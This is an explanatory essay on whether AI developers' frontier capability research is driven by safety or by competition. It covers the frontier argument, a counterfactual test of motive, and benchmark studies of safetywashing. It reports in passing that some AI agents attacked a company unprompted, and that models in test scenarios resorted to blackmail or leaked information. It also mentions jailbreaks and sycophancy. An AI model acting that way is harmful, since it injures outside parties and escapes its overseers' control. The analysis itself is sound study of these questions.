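# Can AI developers' safety-motivated capability research be told apart from competitive capability research?

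## What exactly is to be distinguished?

Capability research is work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, whatever the reason for doing it. Several of the companies that do most of it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, say they build more powerful systems partly for safety. They say they want to study the dangers, give defenders better tools, or keep less careful rivals from taking the lead. Critics answer that a company racing for money and influence would do much the same work and give much the same reasons. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they are using the same words to ask different questions.

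Suppose two companies train the same large model with the same data and the same number of chips, and take the same number of months. One company says it needs the model to study risks that weaker models do not show, while the other says it wants to lead the market. What differences could an observer see?

Almost nothing distinguishes safety-motivated from competitive capability research during the training itself. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a developer might divide its computing power ("compute") and collects earlier findings on what outsiders can check. They can detect and count compute. Monitoring on the chips can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and cloud providers can see whether a job is training (building a model) or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Gan notes that telling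 safety research from capability research is harder. In the example, all of these measurements would come out the same. Mission statements would not help much either, because leading developers' published purposes closely resemble one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise of research on the "opportunities and risks of AI" and Google DeepMind's promise of a "holistic approach to responsibility and safety".

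So the observer has to look at what each company does besides training the model. It would be informative if the company that spoke of risks kept the model in-house for half a year and published experiments on it, while its competitor put the model on sale within a week. But the first company also has to pay for its chips, so it may well sell access too, and the competitor has customers who dislike models that misbehave, so it will run safety tests. These pressures make the two companies' records look more alike.

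In Gan's model, a developer uses compute for capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; for safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm; and for serving customers. The same chips can do all three, so nobody can identify safety research by the hardware it runs on. Anthropic, in a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan also reports that, in one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure alone doesn't show how the money was divided between safety and capability research.

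The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a variety of tasks. The frontier therefore moves, and a law needs a more stable definition. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computational operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). That definition doesn't depend on motive, so if the model in the example is large enough, it counts as a frontier model for both companies.

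### Motive, content and effect

Any piece of research has a motive (why the developer does it), content (what the work consists of), and an effect (what it brings about). Even careful definitions of safety research differ in which of these they use. Gan defines it by effect, as work that makes models less likely to cause harm. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define it by aim, as work whose purpose is to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On their definition, a project that fails completely is still safety research, and a commercial project that happens to prevent a disaster is not. Gan's definition, read strictly, gives the opposite answer in both cases.

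Each of the three can change while the others stay fixed. The two companies above differ only in motive, if they release the same model in the same way. A developer that wants its chatbot to stop giving dangerous advice about medicines could train a model that knows more pharmacology, which is capability research, or train the existing model to decline when it is unsure, which is safety research. These two projects differ in content, but they have the same motive and might prevent the same number of poisonings.

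The effect of capability research can also vary by itself, and it can even run against the developer's motive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most intellectual work), contains a short argument for this. Safety researchers use current AI systems in their work. If developers race and progress doubles in speed, systems at any given level of capability stay current for half as long, so researchers get less safety work out of each level. The same training run, started for sincere safety reasons, could therefore leave less safety progress at every stage if rivals all speed up in response than if they ignore it. The argument assumes that researchers don't make up the lost time by working faster with stronger systems. Believers in the frontier argument, which holds that a developer must build systems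 at or near the frontier to make AI safer, would dispute that assumption.

A single technique often has several effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, observes that this makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. According to the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can raise accuracy and give some indication of how the model reached its answer. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 to keep AI systems in line with human goals and which also improved accuracy in classifying images. The post also gives the example of a chess program. If alignment means getting a system to do what its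 programmer intends, and the programmer intends the program to win, then a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned.

Testing for dangerous abilities raises a similar difficulty about content. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester has to elicit that ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some of this testing as an area of mutual interest, which developers could share, but warns that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. The testing is clearly meant to protect people, but others could use the same methods to get more out of the model.

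For these reasons, the effects of research are a poor guide to its motive. Ngo adds that researchers often discover the uses of their work only along the way, and that people who worry about misaligned AI disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how hard the problem is. A company can exploit this confusion by presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which critics call safetywashing. It can also be wrong about what its research will do.

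### Mixed motives and a test for them

Large AI developers clearly have more than one motive. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it put a "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity at the front of its prospectus. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term in the 318-page document (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). The prospectus also makes a commercial case. As the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems improve their own successors, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace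 safety.

None of this shows that the stated purpose is insincere. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so commercial reasons are bound to be prominent in them, and a company that cared only about safety would still need the money. The important question is which reason affects what the company does. This suggests a counterfactual test of whether the company would act differently if the safety reason disappeared, and whether it would act differently if the competitive reason disappeared.

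| If the safety reason disappeared | If the competitive reason disappeared | What explains the work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would act differently | The developer would carry on | Safety |
| The developer would carry on | The developer would act differently | Competition |
| The developer would act differently | The developer would act differently | Both, since each makes a difference |
| The developer would carry on | The developer would carry on | Either reason is enough alone, or some other reason is at work |

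The last row covers a developer that sincerely believes its new model will reduce risk, but would train the same model on the same schedule for the revenue alone. Its safety reason is real but doesn't change what it does. Capability research counts as safety-motivated only if the developer would not do it, or would do it differently, without the expectation that it reduces risk, so this work does not qualify. Few people doubt that companies want revenue and standing. The dispute is over whether concern for safety changes what they do, so the definition tests for that, even if it may seem harsh on the sincere developer.

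Whether a safety motive changes how a company does its research matters as much as whether the company would do the research without it. For example, a company might train a model in any case, but without the safety motive release it three months earlier or skip outside testing. Safety then explains the delay and the testing, and competition may explain the rest. A single verdict on a whole company will usually be too coarse.

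Some developers say they must lead because their rivals are careless. Imagining the rivals away would remove this safety reason along with the competitive one, so the test could not separate the two. A better question is whether the company would still want to lead if its rivals remained but leading brought it no revenue, talent, standing or power beyond what its safety work needed. A developer that treats money and market position as means to safety should answer yes, but a lying developer would presumably say the same. Since nobody can observe the counterfactual case, the best substitute is usually a real occasion on which the developer had to choose between safety and advantage.

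### The same people at the same parties

Scott Alexander argued in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that observers can't guess AI researchers' motives from where they work, though they often can in other industries. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community", with Exxon and Shell doing "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club doing "fossil fuel safety", and everyone going to the same parties. He wrote that this is the situation in AI, where capability work is "poorly differentiated" from safety work and two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest capability companies.

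Alexander also gave a comparison that people inside those companies would probably prefer. Building AI and making it safe might go together like building aeroplanes and preventing them from crashing, so it would be unsurprising for one firm to employ both kinds of engineer. Which comparison fits depends on whether safety work can keep up with AI development. Alexander noted that many people in AI safety think that a badly aligned system could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align AI, and that the best hope is delay. To them, advancing AI looks counterproductive. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, suggests that the two groups are close because both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI is the most useful tool for building it. Oil executives and environmentalists share no such goal. Either way, a person's job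 on a safety team, or a company's large safety team, is weaker evidence of motive than the equivalent would be in the oil business.

Perhaps this is why arguments about AI research so easily become arguments about people. TW123 (2023), in *ThomasW's Quick takes*, a post on an effective altruism forum, described a recurring dispute. Some people say that AI companies pretend to do alignment research while doing capabilities research, and others say that good alignment research is impossible without capability gains. TW123 suggested that underneath, people are often wondering roughly "is x a good person for doing this research?" This is one forum user's impression, but it would explain why the technical argument settles so little. Someone who doubts a company's character will not change their mind because one of its training methods reduces harmful answers.

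TW123 proposed replacing the question of character with two others. The first is whether the research has a real chance of reducing extinction-level risk from AI, after counting the harm it might do by bringing dangerous systems sooner. The second is whether the market, the government, public opinion and social status already reward it enough. The second question is close to the counterfactual test, but it concerns incentives rather than intentions, and outsiders can judge incentives more easily. Incentives don't always match intentions, since a company may do rewarded work for the sake of safety or unrewarded work out of vanity. Character is also not quite as irrelevant as the proposal implies, because anyone who has to rely on a company's future decisions has good reason to care how it behaves when the rewards work against safety.

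### Who needs an answer

Regulators mostly need to know about the content of research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development by law, would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 25 percent, on safety research. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find it very difficult to decide what counts, because companies know more than the regulator does and most research will probably be "a mixture of safety and capabilities". It therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, so that a company using that compute for capability research would bear the full cost while all its competitors benefited. The regulator would start with a share low enough, perhaps 5 percent, that little harm would follow even if all of it went to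 capabilities. This rule relies on incentives, so the regulator doesn't have to determine anyone's intentions. A proposal from the think tank IFP would have the government encourage companies, once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, to move resources towards making that research safer or towards spreading existing AI more widely. To the extent that companies chose safety, someone would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

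Employees need to know about motive, at least if they are taking a job because of what the company has promised. A researcher who joins a safety team is relying on decisions the company has not yet made, such as whether it will delay a product when the team finds a fault. The effect of the researcher's own work also matters, and it may not be good even if the employer means well.

For funders, the most important question is whether the market would have paid for the research anyway, because if so, a donor's money is wasted. The sums can be large. Alexander recalled that Anthropic raised $580 million early on, mostly from effective altruists and members of the overlapping rationalist community who found its safety-conscious pitch convincing. Labels also affect where money goes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect whom outsiders treat as experts and how the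 field sets its priorities, and that these effects grow stronger once funding bodies build the boundaries into their own structure.

Rival developers are in the hardest position. In its Charter, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A developer that shares this worry and is considering slowing down has to judge its rivals' motives to know whether they would slow down too. Yet a rival's stronger model takes the developer's customers whatever the motive behind it. If the developer speeds up in response, it gives the rival reason to do the same, even when both would have preferred to go slowly. Scholars of international relations call this pattern among states the security dilemma.

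## Why do developers say that safety requires frontier systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both joined a race between AI developers that they have warned could end badly. Their main justification is that safety requires frontier systems. Anthropic's strategy essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), contains the fullest version of this argument.

Anthropic starts from a view about science. Researchers make fast progress only when they can test their ideas against the thing they are studying, and in AI safety that mostly means training models and experimenting on them. Anthropic concedes that this would not by itself require the largest models, since small ones might do. It gives four reasons for thinking that they won't:

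- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level.
- Many safety methods work only on large models. One of them is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and corrects its own answers by a written set of principles.
- The models that worry Anthropic most are future ones, so researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that only large models can provide it.

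Anthropic's view is that paying for access to another company's model would not be enough for safety research. A customer can send questions and read the answers, but interpretability (working out how a network computes what it does), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require the model itself. Researchers can do all three on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may download, so the strength of this argument depends on how far those models trail the frontier.

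Some of the work that Anthropic describes in the same essay doesn't need large models. Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into small models, because small models are too weak to do much harm, and it reported early interpretability successes on small language models. The claim that safety requires frontier systems therefore applies to only part of safety research, and Anthropic does not say how large that part is.

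Anthropic acknowledges that research done for safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It calls its strategy "a balancing act" between these two risks.

### Three kinds of research, and what gets published

Anthropic sorts its projects into three areas. "Capabilities" covers ordinary capability research, such as making language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods for training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. "Alignment science" is research into whether systems are aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether they will still work on stronger models. Anthropic compares the last two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that looks for holes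 in them.

Anthropic openly does capability research, and says the safety purpose of this work is to supply the models that its alignment researchers study. It also says that it generally doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress in the field, and that it used the first version of Claude for safety research before releasing it. But secrecy about capability research is weak evidence of motive, because a company that cared only about its lead would also keep these results to itself.

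When Anthropic shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the line was in the right place. Researchers at Stanford had just published Hyena, a network design meant to rival the one behind today's language models with much less training computation. They credited published interpretability work as an inspiration, so alignment science had helped produce a capability gain. An Anthropic employee replied that the company considers no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighs each release separately, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

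### OpenAI's version

OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This argument is more about influence than experiments. It gives a developer a stronger reason to lead than Anthropic's four points do, because a company that needs authority will want to be visibly ahead, whereas a laboratory that needs a powerful model for experiments can manage with the second-best one.

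Under the Charter, OpenAI would also stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's founders cared from the start about who would develop AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails). According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, Musk was obsessed with the fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, and his corporate bosses would dominate the technology. In 2017, the same fear of domination split the founders. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), published during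 the company's legal fight with Musk, includes emails in which two co-founders refused to give him absolute control because OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

### What changed in 2026

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and gave much more attention to iterative deployment. This is OpenAI's practice of releasing each new level of capability so that society can understand it and adapt before the next one arrives. Altman added that OpenAI needs to make its systems safe and continue its technical work on alignment. But iterative deployment makes the frontier argument much harder to test, because the product launch is itself the safety measure. Under Anthropic's version, an observer can at least ask whether a company studied a model before selling it.

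The new principles contain no promise to step aside for another project. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the Charter's pledge. Altman did not expressly withdraw the pledge, however, and he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI had already shortened its formal mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence that does not mention safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

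Anthropic's position shifted in September, when its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis also expressed support, according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

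In 2023 Anthropic said that it needed stronger models to learn about safety. But in 2026 Amodei described existing models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wanted an extra year or two to learn from them. If he is right, safety researchers have little need of a stronger model this year, and the case for building one must rest mainly on the strategic reasons, such as influence over rivals and the fear of who else might lead.

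Amodei (2026) relied on those reasons in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also defended what he calls the race to the top, in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to copy them. He does not mean by this that Anthropic should build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

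### The argument in six premises

The various statements combine into an argument that a careful developer should build systems at or near the frontier:

1. Some serious dangers appear only in the most capable models.
2. Important safety methods work only on capable models, and researchers need those models themselves rather than a customer's access to them.
3. Capable AI systems can do safety research.
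4. A careful developer with a leading model can improve what its rivals do and what the law requires.
5. If careful developers hold back, less careful ones will lead.
6. The benefits of taking part outweigh the harm of making the whole field move faster.

Any of the first five reasons might justify frontier work if it were strong enough, but each depends on the sixth. The argument is hard to refute because a developer who has to give up one reason can fall back on another.

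Researchers can test the first premise only on models that already exist, by checking whether smaller models show a dangerous behaviour found in a large one, but the models that matter most to Anthropic haven't been built yet. The people best placed to judge also tend to work for the developers. One reader in the LessWrong discussion wrote that if anyone could tell whether the bet was safe, it would be the teams at Anthropic, and that this felt "kind of dangerous".

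A developer who held only this first premise would have no need to lead. It could wait for a rival to release a model, then build and study one of similar strength, losing only the months of warning it would have had by getting there first. Another reader had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company's plan was roughly to stay near the front, so that its research remained relevant, but not to lead, because that would speed up the race. A purely competitive company would have no reason to avoid the lead.

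The second premise is easier to check, because researchers can run the same safety method on models of several sizes. A developer who believed it would want many more safety researchers, including outsiders, to have deep access to its models, while a developer who only wanted to compete would restrict access. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This is a real concession, but the evaluators' main job is to check Anthropic's practices, and a developer who believed the premise would want outsiders to have access for safety research.

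Anthropic argued in 2023 that more honest and correctable models could assist with safety research, and that people would eventually need AI's help to supervise AI. A developer that believed this would put its best models to work on safety before using them to build stronger models, while one motivated by competition would do the reverse. Outsiders can test whether a model is good at safety research, but usually only the company knows which use came first.

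Some evidence supports the influence premise. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but worries that candidates may name the practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead other companies about its importance. In a more public case, OpenAI agreed in September to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic had promised to. A race to the top would produce this sequence, but OpenAI had its own reasons to act after the Hugging Face attack.

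A developer that wanted influence for the sake of safety would give away its safety techniques, even those that helped sell its products. It might also accept second place. Amodei says the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that the "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

The claim that less careful developers would otherwise lead is probably the hardest to check. It requires comparing how careful the companies are, and every founder who has used the argument has ranked their own company first. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google. Some of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-3 model went on to found Anthropic, and Musk left OpenAI and later started xAI. More companies are now in the race, some of them founded out of distrust of the earlier ones. A developer that sincerely believed the claim would be able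 to name a rival it trusted and would agree in advance to give way to it. The Charter's pledge came close to this, although OpenAI would have decided for itself which projects were "value-aligned". A company that wanted only to win would have no use for such a pledge, so OpenAI's behaviour is easier to explain by competition now that its 2026 principles omit the pledge.

Nobody can test the sixth premise directly, since it compares the world with one in which the developer stayed out. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A developer that took this acceleration seriously would avoid publicity for new capabilities, delay some releases and support limits that applied to itself as well as to others. Support for such limits is an ambiguous sign, though, because a leader may gain from a rule that slows everyone. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to buy time "without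 sacrificing commercial advantage".

### The objection that the argument permits too much

Critics object that the frontier argument can justify nearly everything an ordinary competitor would do. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever listed what the company needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It should have the best AI results each year, buy many more chips, more than triple its staff by 2020 and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Without the word "safe", the list would be a normal business plan. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this encourages others to compete on both.

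This doesn't show that the argument is false or that the people who make it are insincere. Defenders can also reply that the argument rules some things out. It doesn't support launching a model before anyone has studied it, or lobbying against limits that would bind every developer equally.

A second objection is that scaling to learn is reckless if the problem is very hard. Anthropic's essay says that making advanced AI safe might be fairly easy, might take a great scientific effort, or might be practically impossible. In the forum discussion, an employee said that the company collectively came close to treating these three possibilities as equally likely, and that even a one-in-three chance of the worst case would be "absolutely terrifying".

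One critic there cited Anthropic's own claim that new abilities can appear without warning. After a slight increase in size, language models had gone from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so about 80 percent of the time. The critic argued that if nobody can predict such jumps, a developer who keeps scaling may encounter a dangerous ability before knowing how to control it. The critic thought it more prudent to stop and work out exactly what had changed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. The critic also noted that Anthropic kept scaling in all three scenarios. If safety was achievable, stronger models would help achieve it, and if it was impossible, they would provide the evidence needed to warn others. An uncharitable reader could conclude that this left "enough free parameters and wiggle room" to justify scaling whatever the objections.

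Anthropic's employees answered that even abrupt changes usually happen over roughly a tenfold increase in computing power, though they would not rule out faster ones. They also said simple safety methods are worth trying first, because in the more hopeful scenarios this work might raise the chance of success from, say, 20 percent to 30 percent, and in the worst ones researchers need to see how the methods fail.

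Amodei gave a different reply in his 2026 essay. Slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because the models of that time could not deceive or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This answers the critic but seems to conflict with "Core views", in which Anthropic gave safety research on the frontier models of 2023 as a major reason for its existence. The two are consistent only if the early models were worth studying mainly as steps towards later ones. Another forum user, looking back in 2026, thought the early models had been better subjects in one respect, because their new abilities were as easy to describe as three-digit arithmetic, whereas the next gains would probably be too vague to study in the same way.

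A developer could answer much of this objection by stating in advance which results would make it stop. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models above a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The critic complained in 2023 that Anthropic had made no binding commitments and had said little about how sounding the alarm would work. A general willingness to stop does not answer that complaint, because a competitor could express it too and never see evidence that would oblige it to act.

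## Can the research itself be sorted into safety work and capability work?

Outsiders can't see the intentions that determine whether a developer would stop or give way to a rival. Some researchers therefore propose judging the research instead, by whether it improves AI systems' safety more than their capabilities.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. They argued that safety researchers concerned about existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, should try to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They also designed a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to analyse the risks and benefits of their own safety papers.

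Suppose two teams each halve the number of harmful answers that a chatbot gives. One team trains the chatbot to recognise dangerous requests, and its maths and coding scores don't change. The other team replaces it with a larger model that does better at everything. Only the first team's result is differential safety progress, an improvement in safety beyond what greater general capability would have brought by itself.

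Recognising such progress requires knowing how much safety the extra capability would have brought on its own. An author's answers on a form are weak evidence of this, since the author usually wants the paper to count as safety research. Two years later, a group that included Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to measure how much safety extra capability brings.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

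They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on this combination, called the first principal component. The component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

Finally, they tested the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This statistic compares only how the models rank. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, so 80 percent means 0.8.

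A made-up example with five models and two capability benchmarks is small enough to work by hand:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Attacks resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 60 | 40 |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model A's score of 40 becomes −1.41 after rescaling. Its maths score becomes −0.71. When scores on two rescaled tests rise together, the first principal component gives each test the same weight, about 0.71. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71), or about −1.5.

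Ranked from weakest to strongest, the models are A, C, B, D, E. Their order on the truthfulness test is the same except that D and E are swapped. The Spearman formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For truthfulness, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resistance to attacks, they add up to 26, so the correlation is −0.3.

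If the company that made C now releases E, it can correctly announce that its truthfulness score has risen from 40 to 60. But stronger models tend to score higher on this test anyway, so the rise is no evidence of any special effort on safety, and presenting it as progress on safety would be safetywashing. Meanwhile, the company's score on attacks has fallen from 70 to 40.

### What the 2024 figures were

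Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40 percent as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark at 67.5 percent was about as strongly correlated with capability as another capability benchmark would be.

| What a high score was meant to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
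| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Stronger models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and they were clearly more sycophantic. Overall, Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

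The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with the chat models' accuracy, while another, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds a term for miscalibration to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always assigns 90 percent confidence has no miscalibration, so its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always assigns 80 percent confidence scores (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.07. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores better despite its worse calibration.

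Developers have reported unsuitable measures as safety results. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some unambiguous questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Performance on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented it as a safety metric. This might be public relations, but Ren and colleagues also describe a more innocent mistake, in which people assume that a paper is about safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Counts of published safety papers can include papers misclassified in this way.

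### Newer models and larger samples

The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the result. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same concern. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative, meaning more capable models did worse. The general patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. BBQ's accuracy score again behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score, although it is often the only bias result companies report when releasing a model.

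Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept the test was meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that allowed free answers. Some of the overlap in the 2024 study may therefore come from format. Its TruthfulQA questions were multiple-choice, like many capability tests, while its jailbreak tests examined what models wrote.

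Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, compared tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. With seven models, two safety tests appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The five-model example above is even less reliable, because a correlation of −0.3 or lower would turn up about a third of the time if the order on the attack test were pure chance.

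Wang and colleagues' results also depended on the scoring formula. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. A company could therefore truthfully describe its R-Judge result as closely tied to capability or as nearly independent of it, depending on which score it reported.

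Some dangers also appear to grow with capability. In Wang and colleagues' fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several independent benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If this pattern holds, developers can't rely on general progress to remove those dangers, and work to reduce them is a better candidate for differential safety progress than work on truthfulness tests.

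### Limits of the measurement

The correlations assess benchmarks rather than research programmes. They describe how safety varies across finished models from different companies. A researcher who makes one model more truthful without changing its general ability has made differential progress, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. Ren and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. But they reply that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant and then gradually stopped doing so, because training a stronger model is an easy way to improve the score.

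As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is worth anything. In Wang and colleagues' R-Judge results, the share of safe records that a model correctly passed was only weakly related to capability, but a program with no intelligence or understanding of safety could get a perfect score on that measure by answering "safe" to every question.

A high correlation between safety and capability scores is ambiguous too. If the companies with the strongest models also do the most safety training, their models will lead on both kinds of test, even if the safety comes entirely from the extra training. A successful safety method that every leading company adopted could have the same effect, making the safety benchmark look like a measure of capability.

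None of this shows why a company does its research. A company that cared only about revenue would still pay for work on jailbreaks to please its customers. Another might train a larger model solely because its safety researchers needed one, and the training would still be capability research. The measurement is more useful for checking companies' claims. A developer that advertises a gain in truthfulness should be able to show that the gain is larger than you would expect from its new model's general ability.

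### Sorting by approach or by risk

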